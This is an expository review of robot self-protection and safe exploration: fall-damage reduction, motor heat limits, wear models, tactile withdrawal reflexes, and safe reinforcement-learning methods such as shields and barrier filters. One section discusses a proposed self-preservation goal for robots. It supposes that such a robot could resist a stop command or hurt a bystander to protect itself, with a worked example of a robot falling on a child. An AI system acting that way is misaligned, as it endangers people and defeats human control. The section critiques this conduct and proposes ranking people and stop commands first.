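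In a simulated test, the researchers gave a battery pack on the robot's back an importance weight of 5 and every other part a weight of 1. In the worst 5% of falls, the force on the battery was at least 811 N, down from at least 3,322 N with equal weights, but the robot matched the requested pose less closely.

They then pushed a real 16 kg robot over with a stick, using ten different end poses, and it took all the falls without noticeable damage. This is encouraging, but they did not report impact forces for these falls, and the system has no fall predictor to trigger the policy.

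Padding can protect a robot from impacts it does not foresee. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes padding made from a material that stays soft in normal movement and stiffens on impact. Bare joints failed after about 20 drops from one metre, while padded ones still worked after more than 40. To decide where to put the padding, the researchers simulated 1,300 falls and found that impacts were concentrated on the outer limbs, hips and torso panels. Scrapped humanoids had damage in similar places.

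### Keeping a motor below its heat limit

A motor's heating grows with the square of its current, and torque is roughly proportional to current. The motor also loses heat to its surroundings. If $T$ is its temperature, $\tau$ its torque and $T_s$ the temperature of the surroundings, a simple model is

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\beta\tau^2-\alpha\,(T-T_s)$$

Doubling the torque therefore quadruples the heating.

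*Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to Disney's robot version of the snowman from *Frozen*. The robot has a heavy head on a slim neck, inside a costume. Fitting the model to 20 minutes of recordings gave $\alpha$ = 0.038, $\beta$ = 0.377 and $T_s$ = 44 °C, much warmer than a room, presumably because the costume traps heat. On ten minutes of new data, the predictions were off by 1.87 °C on average.

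To stay below a limit $T_{\max}$, a motor should warm more slowly as it approaches that limit:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}\le\gamma\,(T_{\max}-T)$$

Combining this rule with the heat model gives the highest torque allowed at each temperature:

$$\tau_{\text{allowed}}=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma\,(T_{\max}-T)+\alpha\,(T-T_s)}{\beta}}$$

With the researchers' values of 80 °C for the limit and 0.312 for $\gamma$, and torque in N·m, this gives:

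| Motor temperature | Highest torque allowed |
|---|---|
| 70 °C | 3.3 N·m |
| 75 °C | 2.7 N·m |
| 80 °C | 1.9 N·m |
| 85 °C | 0 |

At 80 °C and 1.9 N·m, heating and cooling balance, so the motor could continue indefinitely.

Müller and colleagues penalized Olaf's controller during training for exceeding these values, but did not enforce them as a hard cap. They also gave the policy the motor temperatures as an input. When Olaf looked upwards without this training, a neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 s, and the researchers stopped the test to prevent damage. With the training, the robot repeated the same motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. When the motor temperature neared the limit, the robot kept the motor cool enough by moving its head towards a more horizontal position, so it followed the animation less exactly.

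*Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) describes a humanoid that limits the force of its motors to keep their cores from exceeding 80 °C. The temperature sensors sit on the motor housings, but the cores heat up faster, so the controller estimates the core temperature, predicts it 30 s ahead, and calculates how much force each motor can exert within the limit. Under the same load, an old motor and a new one differed by about 15 °C after 90 s, so the software keeps refitting its model of how each motor heats up. It also treats a large change in the fitted values as a sign that something is wrong with the motor.

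A cap is risky for a balancing robot because it may remove the torque that keeps the robot upright. Such a robot needs to walk in a way that heats its motors less, but this is difficult to learn because the motors heat up slowly. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. An extra 10 W of heat raises a motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 s, but eventually by about 20 degrees. Training episodes last only seconds, so they barely show the effect of the extra heat.

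Ségas and colleagues therefore penalized the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept walking in the same way. For a single motor, setting $dT/dt$ to zero gives

$$T_{\text{final}}=T_s+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\tau^2$$

With Olaf's values, a steady torque of 1.5 N·m leads to 66 °C and 2 N·m to 84 °C. The Go2's model calculates the temperatures of 12 motors and the body together, because a hot motor warms its neighbours. A change in gait alters the prediction within one gait cycle, so the policy can learn from the prediction without measuring temperature.

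With 5 kg on its back, the robot walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out. Under a policy without the heat penalty, it had overheated after 19 minutes. In simulation with the 5 kg load, that policy's hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C. Adding a plain penalty on squared torque lowered this to 80 °C, and the heat penalty lowered it to 72 °C. The robot shuts down at about 86 °C, so the simpler torque penalty might also have been enough, but the researchers did not report testing it on hardware.

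In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a rule like Olaf's extended a loaded robot's walk from 7 minutes to more than 26. However, the robot tended to walk cautiously even when its motors were cool. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) adds a second policy that adjusts the first and is meant to keep full performance when the motors are cool.

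### Loads that add up

A gear can also break after many loads that would each be harmless alone. *MOBIUS* (2025) estimates that a gear in a walking and climbing robot would survive about 280,000 cycles at the highest torque used in walking. At one cycle per second, that is about 78 hours.

Real loads vary, so engineers often add up the damage with Miner's rule:

$$D=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of cycles so far at load level $i$, and $N_i$ is the number the part would survive at that level. The part should fail when $D$ reaches about 1. Suppose the gear has been through 140,000 of the heavy cycles and 700,000 cycles at a lighter load, where it could survive 2.8 million. Then $D = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, so the gear has used three quarters of its life.

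*Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) uses this calculation as a reward to teach a robot to handle tools in ways that make them last. *RUL-Aware RRT* (2026) describes a planner that spreads movement across a robot arm's own joints according to how much life each has left, measuring use by the angle a joint has turned. Load also matters. In *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024), an arm's predicted lifetime fell as the share of tasks with a 5 kg load rose. Wear models leave plenty of time to respond, but they can't predict the exact cycle on which a gear will break.

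### Skin that signals harmful contact

A robot has the least time to react when something hits it. In *ReflexArc*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a G1 humanoid with fabric patches that measure pressure 300 times a second. Software detects a hazardous contact within 5 ms. A self-model of the whole body then calculates a pose that moves the struck part away without shifting the robot's balance too far, and the motors receive the command within 10 ms of the contact. When they delayed the same reflex by 20 ms, about one cycle of a typical learned controller, the impulse of the contact was 2.15 times as large.

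The robot's balance controller would normally treat this withdrawal as an error and correct it. The software prevents this by subtracting the withdrawal from the joint angles the controller receives and adding it back to the controller's commands.

Many electronic skins signal "pain" when a reading crosses a threshold, but the threshold may have little to do with damage. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered a robot arm with ten air-filled pads. The arm ignores pressure changes below 6 hPa, and its pain signal reaches its maximum at 20 hPa. They chose these values from preliminary trials with that arm and skin. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* describes a sensor for artificial limbs that signals pain from 12.80 kPa, a threshold based on a change in the sensor's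 own electrical behaviour. To warn of damage, a skin would need thresholds based on the loads at which the parts underneath break.

Babayeva and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare three withdrawal movements. Participants felt safest with a fixed movement, which was the same wherever they touched the arm, but they considered moving directly away from the touch the most appropriate reaction. A reflex that protects the robot well can therefore still make people nearby feel less safe.

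### Should self-protection be a goal?

In all of these systems, engineers decided what to protect and how much it mattered. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own goal of self-preservation. Their model is homeostasis, by which an organism keeps its internal state within the range it needs to survive. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they propose building robots that can sense threats to their existence and would develop feelings to guide their survival. In principle, such a robot could avoid dangers that no engineer had listed.

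A robot that values its body may protect it at a bystander's expense. It may also resist being stopped, because it can't protect itself while it is switched off. A robot can endanger bystanders even without a survival goal. Neither SafeFall's reward nor Disney's falling reward includes a penalty for hitting a person, so a robot trained with either could land on someone to protect its head. The reflex in *ReflexArc* avoids collisions between the robot's own parts, but it doesn't account for people nearby.

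A robot that adds the forces on people to the same weighted sum can still hurt someone to protect itself. Suppose each newton on the robot's head adds 1,000 to the sum, as in SafeFall, and each newton on a person adds 100. If the robot falls to the left, its head hits the floor with 50 N, which adds 50,000. If it falls to the right, its arm hits a child with 300 N, which adds only 30,000, so the robot falls on the child. If each newton on a person added 200, the robot would fall to the left instead, but only while the blow to its head stayed below 60 N.

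Engineers can avoid such trade-offs by giving the robot a fixed order of priorities:

1. Keep only the actions with the least predicted harm to people.
2. Among those, keep the ones that obey a command to stop.
3. Among the rest, choose the action that does the least damage to the robot.
4. Use the task to decide between actions that are still equal.

With this order, the robot in the example falls to the left, no matter how expensive its head is. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, from 1942, also rank people first, obedience second and the robot's own existence third. The constrained reinforcement learning described earlier partly achieves this ordering by limiting average harm to people separately from the reward.

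A fixed order still depends on good predictions. If the robot doesn't detect the child, it may still fall to the right. A command to stop also needs a careful definition if the robot would collapse without power. The robot may have to keep its motors running until it has knelt or sat down, and engineers would have to distinguish this from resisting the command.

Robot experiments partly support both sides. Self-regulation clearly helps, since it let Olaf run for an hour instead of 40 seconds. But Olaf has no general survival goal, only a temperature limit that engineers set, and the Go2 improved without measuring its temperature. So these benefits don't show that a robot needs to value its own existence.

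Olaf also shows a mild form of the conflict, because it sacrificed some performance to protect a motor. That is harmless in a cartoon character, but a robot carrying one end of a stretcher might protect a motor by lowering its end. Protecting the robot can also protect its surroundings. In the padding tests by Wang and colleagues, bare joints damaged both themselves and the concrete floor, while padded joints left no visible damage on the floor. Neither the Olaf nor the SafeFall experiments tested whether a robot would resist a command to stop, so they can't settle that part of the objection.

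## How can a robot explore safely with an incomplete model?

A robot with no information about its body or surroundings cannot explore safely, because it cannot rule out that its first action will be fatal. Vignola, Lee and colleagues point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. Every method of safe exploration therefore starts with knowledge from an engineer, a simulator or earlier data. The methods differ in how much prior knowledge they need and what they guarantee.

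### Being able to get back

Many exploration methods send a learner to the states it has visited least. This works if the learner can get from any state to any other (a property called ergodicity), but robots often can't. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes "fatal states", which a learner can enter but never leave.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, made the way back into a condition. They compare it to how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The novice lifts it a little, puts it down again, and stays low enough that switching off the engine would still be safe. In their formulation, a call to return home comes at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is safe at level $p$ if some return policy $\pi_{\text{return}}$ satisfies

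$$\Pr\big(\text{the robot reaches home from } s_T \text{ using } \pi_{\text{return}}\big)\ \ge\ p$$

where the probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about its world. The same return policy has to work across the possible worlds. Suppose the only way home is to the left in one possible world and to the right in the other, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way home certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which one it is, so it shouldn't set out.

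Planning with an average of the possible worlds is also unsafe. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be climbable or too steep. The averaged model gives each attempt a 50% chance, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds seems to be 99.9%. But if the slope is too steep, all ten will fail.

Finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to check. They tested it on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured exploration by how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps:

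| Required chance of getting back | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the averaged model did just as badly, even with a nominal safety requirement of 98%. Among the cautious rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more, so someone still has to decide how much risk to the rover is acceptable.

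### Braking before a wall

Later methods mostly follow the same recipe:

1. The robot starts in a safe set, a group of states from which it can stay out of harm.
2. A backup controller keeps the robot in that set or brings it back.
3. A model predicts the result of each action, with a bound on the error.
4. The robot allows only actions that are safe in the worst case within that bound.
5. Among these, it prefers actions that could bring a high reward or teach it something.
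6. New data tighten the bound, so the robot can allow more actions.

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, and it believes that its brakes slow it by between 2 and 4 m/s². Its backup controller is full braking. Ignoring reaction time, a robot with speed $v$ and distance $D$ to the wall is in the safe set if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}}\le D$$

where $a_{\min}$ is the weakest braking it considers possible. At 2 m/s it must plan for 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m.

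The robot then makes some braking trials in open space. From 2 m/s it stops in 0.67 m, give or take about 4 cm, which puts its braking between about 2.8 and 3.2 m/s². It now needs to plan for only 0.71 m. It could also approach the wall faster:

| Believed braking | Stopping distance to plan for at 2 m/s | Highest speed 1 m from the wall, worst case | Same, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 m/s² | 1.00 m | 2.00 m/s | 2.83 m/s |
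| 2.8 to 3.2 m/s² | 0.71 m | 2.37 m/s | 2.53 m/s |

The robot takes only actions that are safe in the worst case, and uses the best case to estimate what it might gain by learning more. Before the trials, learning more could have raised its speed by up to 0.83 m/s. Afterwards it could add at most 0.16 m/s, so further trials may not be worth the time.

A safety filter can apply the same rule to any controller. Suppose the robot is 1.1 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s and still using the wider range, and its controller commands it to continue at that speed for another 0.1 s. The robot would then be 0.9 m from the wall and could need up to 1.0 m to stop, so the filter replaces the command with full braking.

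### When the true value is outside the range

If the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 m to stop, and it will hit the wall at 1 m/s if it starts braking 1.0 m away. The mathematics is still correct, but the safety guarantee holds only if the robot's true braking is between 2 and 4 m/s².

A load could cause such an error. Suppose the robot weighs 30 kg and its motors can brake with 90 N, which slows it at 3 m/s². With another 30 kg on board, the same force slows it at only 1.5 m/s². The data from the earlier trials were accurate, but the robot carried no load in them, so relying on them now makes matters worse. The robot starts braking 0.71 m from the wall and hits it at about 1.4 m/s.

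A slow test in open space would reveal the problem with little risk. The loaded robot takes 8.3 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, while even the weakest braking in the original range would stop it in 6.3 cm. However, the robot can use this result to predict its braking at 2 m/s only if braking doesn't change abruptly with speed. Safe exploration always needs such an assumption, since the robot must judge states it hasn't yet visited.

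### Staying in the bowl

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) made this assumption explicit in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They require the dynamics to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning a small change in state or action can change the result only by a limited amount. Their robot also starts with a rough model and a policy that works in a small region.

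A Gaussian process learns the errors of the rough model. This statistical method predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near existing data and grows further away. The safety proof assumes that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics $f$ satisfy

$$|f(x,u)-\mu(x,u)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x,u)$$

for every state $x$ and action $u$ at once. The factor $\beta$ sets the width of the error bound.

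To turn this bound into a safe set, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, which works like height in a bowl. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step under the policy lowers $V$, the robot moves down to the goal and never leaves the bowl. Because the next state is uncertain, the worst case has to be lower:

$$V(\mu(x,u))+L_V\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u)<V(x)$$

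Here $L_V$ is an upper limit on how steep the bowl is. Suppose the robot is at height 0.50 and the model predicts 0.42 for the next step. If the uncertainty is 0.05, the worst case is 0.47, which is still below 0.50, so the step passes. The same prediction with an uncertainty of 0.10 fails because the worst case is 0.52. The step can pass later if more data reduces the uncertainty.

The software checks this condition on a grid of states, with an extra margin for the gaps between them. It then finds the largest height $c$ below which every state passes. The robot may take an exploratory action that leads uphill, as long as it stays below $c$ even in the worst case. Among these actions, the robot tries the one with the most uncertain result. After each measurement, the software updates the model and the policy, and recalculates the region.

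Using the current policy as a backup also answers an objection by Moldovan and Abbeel, who argued that a list of safe states is not enough. If crossing an icy patch carries a 1% risk of falling, a robot has only a 37% chance of crossing it 100 times without a fall, so the safety of a state depends on what the robot does from there. Berkenkamp and colleagues define a state as safe only under a specific policy that the robot will follow from that state.

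They prove that, with high probability, the robot never leaves the true safe region while learning. In an idealized version of the algorithm, the robot also explores nearly everything it can safely reach from its starting set. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) had used a similar idea for problems with a finite number of states. Its algorithm visits a state only if the learner can get there safely and return to the earlier safe set, and it favours uncertain states that could enlarge that set.

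The 2017 test used a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright, with a motor too weak to lift it back once it had tilted too far. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown and the policy performed much better. The pendulum never fell during learning.

The theoretical error bound was too cautious to be practical, so Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced it with two standard deviations ($\beta = 2$). This gives high confidence about each state separately, but not about all states together, so the experiment had a weaker guarantee than the theorem. The grid also becomes too large for complex robots. A pendulum has two state variables, its angle and speed, so a grid with ten values per variable has 100 points. A humanoid with 29 joints has 58 joint angles and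 speeds, so its grid would have $10^{58}$ points.

### Plans that end somewhere safe

The robot can check only the path it is about to take, rather than certify a whole region as safe. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. In model predictive control, a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then plans again from its new state.

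Every plan must end in a known safe set, whichever plausible model is true. If the robot can't find a new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one into the safe set. It therefore always has a safe action if the error bounds hold.

Unlike earlier work, their method does not treat the errors at different steps as independent. This matters because a robot that brakes less well than expected now will probably do so at the next step too. If each of 25 steps has an error of 1 cm, the errors add up to 25 cm when they are all in the same direction, but typically to only about 5 cm when they are independent, because some cancel out.

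Koller and colleagues prove that the robot stays within its safety constraints with high probability if its Gaussian process model meets their regularity assumptions. The guarantee covers the whole predicted path, so it becomes more conservative as the plan gets longer.

### Learning without resets

In many experiments, the robot returns to a starting position after each attempt. This is easy in a simulator, but in a real room somebody may have to carry the robot back. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents SageDynX, an algorithm that learns during one continuous run.

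The algorithm keeps a set of all the models that fit the data so far. Each plan must avoid harm and end in the safe set under all of these models. At least one of them must also predict that the plan will lead to a state where the dynamics are still uncertain, because reaching that state would give the robot useful data. The robot might miss it, since it can't steer precisely with an incomplete model, but a large enough miss is also useful because it shows that the model was inaccurate somewhere along the way.

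The size of a telling miss depends on how errors grow. If the model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step, and each step multiplies earlier errors by up to $L$, the error after $h$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1})$$

plus the effect of random disturbances. With an error of 1 mm per step, 20 steps give at most 2 cm if $L = 1$, about 6 cm if $L = 1.1$ and 6.6 m if $L = 1.5$. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their performance analysis grows exponentially with the planning horizon when $L$ is above 1. Long plans for an unstable body would therefore need a very accurate model.

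Like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, the robot must always be able to return, but it rarely has to. After each informative measurement, it can plan again from where it is. It stops exploring when the best reward still possible is close to the reward it can already guarantee. In the braking example, these are 2.53 and 2.37 m/s.

The guarantee holds throughout learning with a chosen high probability, and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of model updates. For these results, Prajapat and colleagues assume known limits on random disturbances and on how irregular the dynamics can be. They also assume an initial safe set of states where the robot's model is already accurate and the robot can steer from any state to any other. The policy is nearly optimal only among those the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, a robot that could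 walk slowly and run fast without falling, but fell at every speed in between, might never discover running.

In simulation tests with ten random seeds per vehicle, SageDynX controlled a drone with six state variables and a car with four. The drone had to trace a heart shape despite aerodynamic disturbances, and the car had to follow a track. Both deviated from the ideal path while learning and then came close to it. Their accumulated error was about a tenth of the error with two alternative methods, one that never learned and one that explored before turning to the task. Planning one control sequence for the car took about 32 ms, fast enough for about 30 updates a second.

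Prajapat and colleagues also prove a limit on how quickly any algorithm can learn in the worst case. For the smoothest dynamics they consider, the number of measurements needed grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is now the accepted loss of performance. Halving that loss therefore requires at least four times as many measurements.

### Testing a policy in many possible bodies

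Checking every plausible model is usually impossible, since there are infinitely many. Vignola and colleagues draw a finite number of them at random. Before each episode, the robot looks for a policy that earns a high reward under the average model and keeps the predicted cost low in every sampled model $f^m$:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M$$

As before, $J_c$ is the expected cost of a run and $d$ is its limit. The margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the true dynamics and the closest sample. This method rejects a policy if it causes too much harm in any one of the models. The four-legged robot of 2006 also kept a set of possible self-models, but used them to choose informative movements.

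The safety proof needs enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth. If a random sample is close with probability $q$, the chance that none of them is close falls below $\delta$ when

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With $q$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 1%, this requires 459 samples. But $q$ shrinks quickly as the number of state variables grows. If a sample has a 10% chance of being close in each variable, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being close in all six, and the robot would need 4.6 million samples. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

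They also require each policy to gather a minimum amount of information. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the robot doesn't explore any further. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, the robot has learned enough and stops exploring.

The guarantee is weaker than that of Prajapat and colleagues because it limits only the expected harm in each run, so a harmful step can still occur, and because the robot needs a reset between runs. It also requires at least one policy that is safe under all the models considered possible at the start.

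In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the method stayed within its cost limit throughout training over five random seeds. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. The researchers also used the method on a real remote-controlled car, with an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. The car learned to drive around a pile of tyres while making 60 control decisions a second. It started with a policy and model trained on earlier real drives and stayed within the cost limit in all three runs. The proof applies to Gaussian processes, so this result is evidence about the general approach but does not confirm the theorem.

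### A backup controller on standby

The methods so far make the learner plan safely. Another approach lets the learner propose any action, then checks each one before the robot carries it out. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) call this check a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*.

The shield simulates the robot taking the proposed action once and then switching to the backup controller. A Gaussian process predicts the resulting states, each surrounded by an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits and the last one lies in a region where the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the proof concerns only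 the backup controller and the predictions.

An engineer has to supply the backup controller and the region where it works. The proof also assumes that the error bounds are correct and that the predicted states roughly follow a bell curve. The total risk is bounded by adding up the risk of each step, so with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%.

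At the end of training, the shielded robots had no safety violations in any of ten simulated environments. They had some early in training, because the Gaussian process did not yet have enough data for accurate error bounds. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to protect a robot while it learns, because a physical robot would need good data before its first shielded step.

Safety also reduced performance in some tasks. In one, a cart had to move at a target speed while balancing a pole. The shielded policy earned 30.7 points and was always safe by the end. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits unsafe behavior only on average, earned 152 points and was safe 98% of the time.

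The largest test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller controlled the robot throughout. The robot scored 1,000 points, the full reward for staying upright, but it did not learn to hop. Goodall and Belardinelli think this happened because it is hard to find a large enough region where a simple controller can keep such a body safe.

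### Margins based on past errors

A robot can also set its safety margin directly from how wrong its recent predictions were. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, combine this idea with a model of the form

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k)+g(x_k)\,u_k$$

Such a model is "control-affine", which means that in any given state, doubling the command $u_k$ doubles its effect. This holds for many robot arms and drones, and it makes the nearest safe command easy to calculate. For a simulated drone, the calculation took 0.44 ms, compared with 3.27 ms for a model without this structure.

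The filter uses a barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A command is acceptable if

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)+S$$

where $\gamma$ limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.7, so the robot can use up at most 70% of its remaining distance to the edge in one step, less the margin $S$. If $h$ is 0.50 and $S$ is 0.05, the next value must be at least 0.20.

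The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the sizes of past errors. For a 2% failure rate, the software starts with a margin large enough to cover about 98% of past errors. It widens the margin when a new error exceeds it, and gradually narrows the margin after a series of small errors. This helps when conditions change, but the software widens the margin only after a prediction has been wrong. That is acceptable if the robot still has room to spare, but too late if the first large error takes the robot past the edge of the safe area.

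The researchers gave both test robots a wrong initial self-model. For a pole on a cart, it overstated the cart's mass by 50% and halved the mass of the pole. For the drone, it understated the mass by 20% and left out the wind. They repeated each simulation 100 times and counted a run as safe only if the robot never left the safe set during training:

| Safety check | Pole on a cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|
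| None, with an earlier learning method | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier without a margin for model error | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier with the adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

The violations without a margin were mostly small, so even a modest allowance for error made a large difference. The results are better than the guarantee, which allows a 2% failure rate at each step. If failures were independent, 50 steps would have a 64% chance of at least one. The method needs a basic physical model and a suitable safe set from the start, and the researchers have not yet tested it on physical robots.

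### What a safety filter must already know

Model-free learning improves a policy from rewards without building a model of the dynamics. It can still be safe during training if a filter checks every action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the performance the learner can eventually reach.

Their perfect filter blocks an action only if it could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, and it always has a safe replacement. The robot can therefore try any action safely while learning. A policy that is optimal with the filter on is also the best safe policy for the real robot, as long as the filter stays on. The proof requires that the robot never fail, while the methods above require only a high probability of safety.

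Prajapat and colleagues, by contrast, say that safety filters usually can't preserve a learner's guarantee of optimal performance. The two views are compatible, because real filters are rarely perfect. A filter that keeps the robot still is safe but prevents it from learning anything useful, and Hopper's shield came close to doing this.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting walls or pillars. For both filters, they first used a simulator to learn a fallback policy and a function that estimates which states are safe. One filter used that estimate. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, and checked whether the car would stop safely.

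The filter that simulated each action had no violations in either task over five random seeds. The filter that relied on the learned estimate had some, but fewer than CPO or a standard learner whose only penalty for a violation was the end of the attempt. With either filter, the final policies performed at least as well as those of the unfiltered learners. On the circle task, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the car wasted less time on attempts that ended at a wall.

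The learner itself needed no model, but the filter needed a good deal of knowledge. The braking robot's filter needs the same kinds:

| What the filter must know | In the braking example |
|---|---|
| Which outcomes count as harm | Hitting the wall |
| The current state | Speed and distance to the wall |
| How actions change the state, and how wrong this prediction can be | Braking of at least 2 m/s² |
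| A fallback action | Full braking |
| Where the fallback still works | Any speed and distance with $v^2/4\le D$ |

The last three rows depend on the robot's self-model as well as on the floor. Oh and colleagues could check their car in the simulator it drove in, so its predicted stops matched its actual ones. A physical car carrying a load missing from its self-model would stop later than its filter predicted, so the filter could approve an action that ends in a collision.

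## Do safe-learning methods hold up with learned world models and real robots?

The guarantees for safe exploration depend on a bound on the model's error, which for the braking robot was a range for a single number. A robot that works from camera images may use a network with millions of parameters, and its designers usually can't prove how wrong the network's predictions might be. Instead of a proven bound, they use an estimate learned from data and measure how often harm still occurs. This has greatly reduced harm in simulated tasks and in a few tests with robot arms, but hasn't eliminated it.

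### Predicting costs from camera images

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, most of which have nothing to do with danger. A latent world model compresses the image first and makes its predictions in the compressed form:

1. An encoder turns the latest image and sensor readings into a much shorter description, the latent state.
2. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
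3. Other networks estimate the reward and the cost of each latent state.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 to follow a whole series of actions without moving the robot.

In symbols,

$$z_t=E(o_t,\hat z_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t),\qquad \hat c_t=C(z_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the image with the sensor readings, $z_t$ the latent state, $a_t$ the action and $c_t$ the cost. A hat marks a prediction. The model's knowledge of the body is implicit, so a planner can't query it for the length of the arm.

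Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, use such a model to plan. At each step, the planner tries about 500 series of 15 actions in the model. It scales the predicted cost of each series up to a full episode of 1,000 steps and compares it with a limit of 2. Leaving out discounting, a series passes if

$$\frac{1000}{15}\sum_{t=1}^{15}\hat c_t<2$$

The predicted costs must therefore add up to less than 0.03, so a series fails if it includes even one likely collision. If enough series pass, the planner keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise it keeps those with the lowest cost. It then tries new series similar to the ones it kept. After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action and plans again.

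The limit is 2 rather than 0 because the predicted cost is rarely exactly zero, even in a safe state, so a limit of 0 could rule out every plan. A faster version of SafeDreamer plans in advance by training a policy inside the world model.

### What a "cost" counts

The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe-learning methods (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Huang and colleagues chose five tasks in which a simple robot has to reach a goal, push a box or press a button without hitting obstacles. After 2 million training steps, the faster version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a latent world model, with 94.3% lower penalties for safety violations.

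On two racing tasks, they compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, a similar learner that ignores costs:

| Task | What adds to the cost | DreamerV3, cost per episode | SafeDreamer, cost per episode | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | Each step in which a wheel skids | 580 | 0.04 | −2% |
| FormulaOne | Hitting barriers or fences | 56 | 0.43 | −21% |

A cost in these tasks records an unwanted event, often as one point for each step in which it happens, and doesn't measure force, injury or damage. A step in which a car grazes an obstacle adds the same cost as one in which it hits the obstacle at full speed, and a skid on an empty track adds as much as a collision in another task. The robots in the five main tasks drive on flat ground, so these tasks don't involve falls, and a robot that never moves gets a perfect safety score.

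Few safety violations on one simulated body also can't show how a method copes with an error in its self-model. The benchmark *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) made this easier to test by letting researchers change a robot's mass and inertia and disturb its commands and sensor readings.

### Harm before the policy is finished

The table gives the costs of finished policies. Huang and colleagues separately track the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Over 2 million steps, even a rate of 0.001 means 2,000 unsafe steps. Huang and colleagues say their robots behaved safely from early in training, but their claim of "nearly zero-cost" performance applies to the final policies, and the world model's first data came from random actions.

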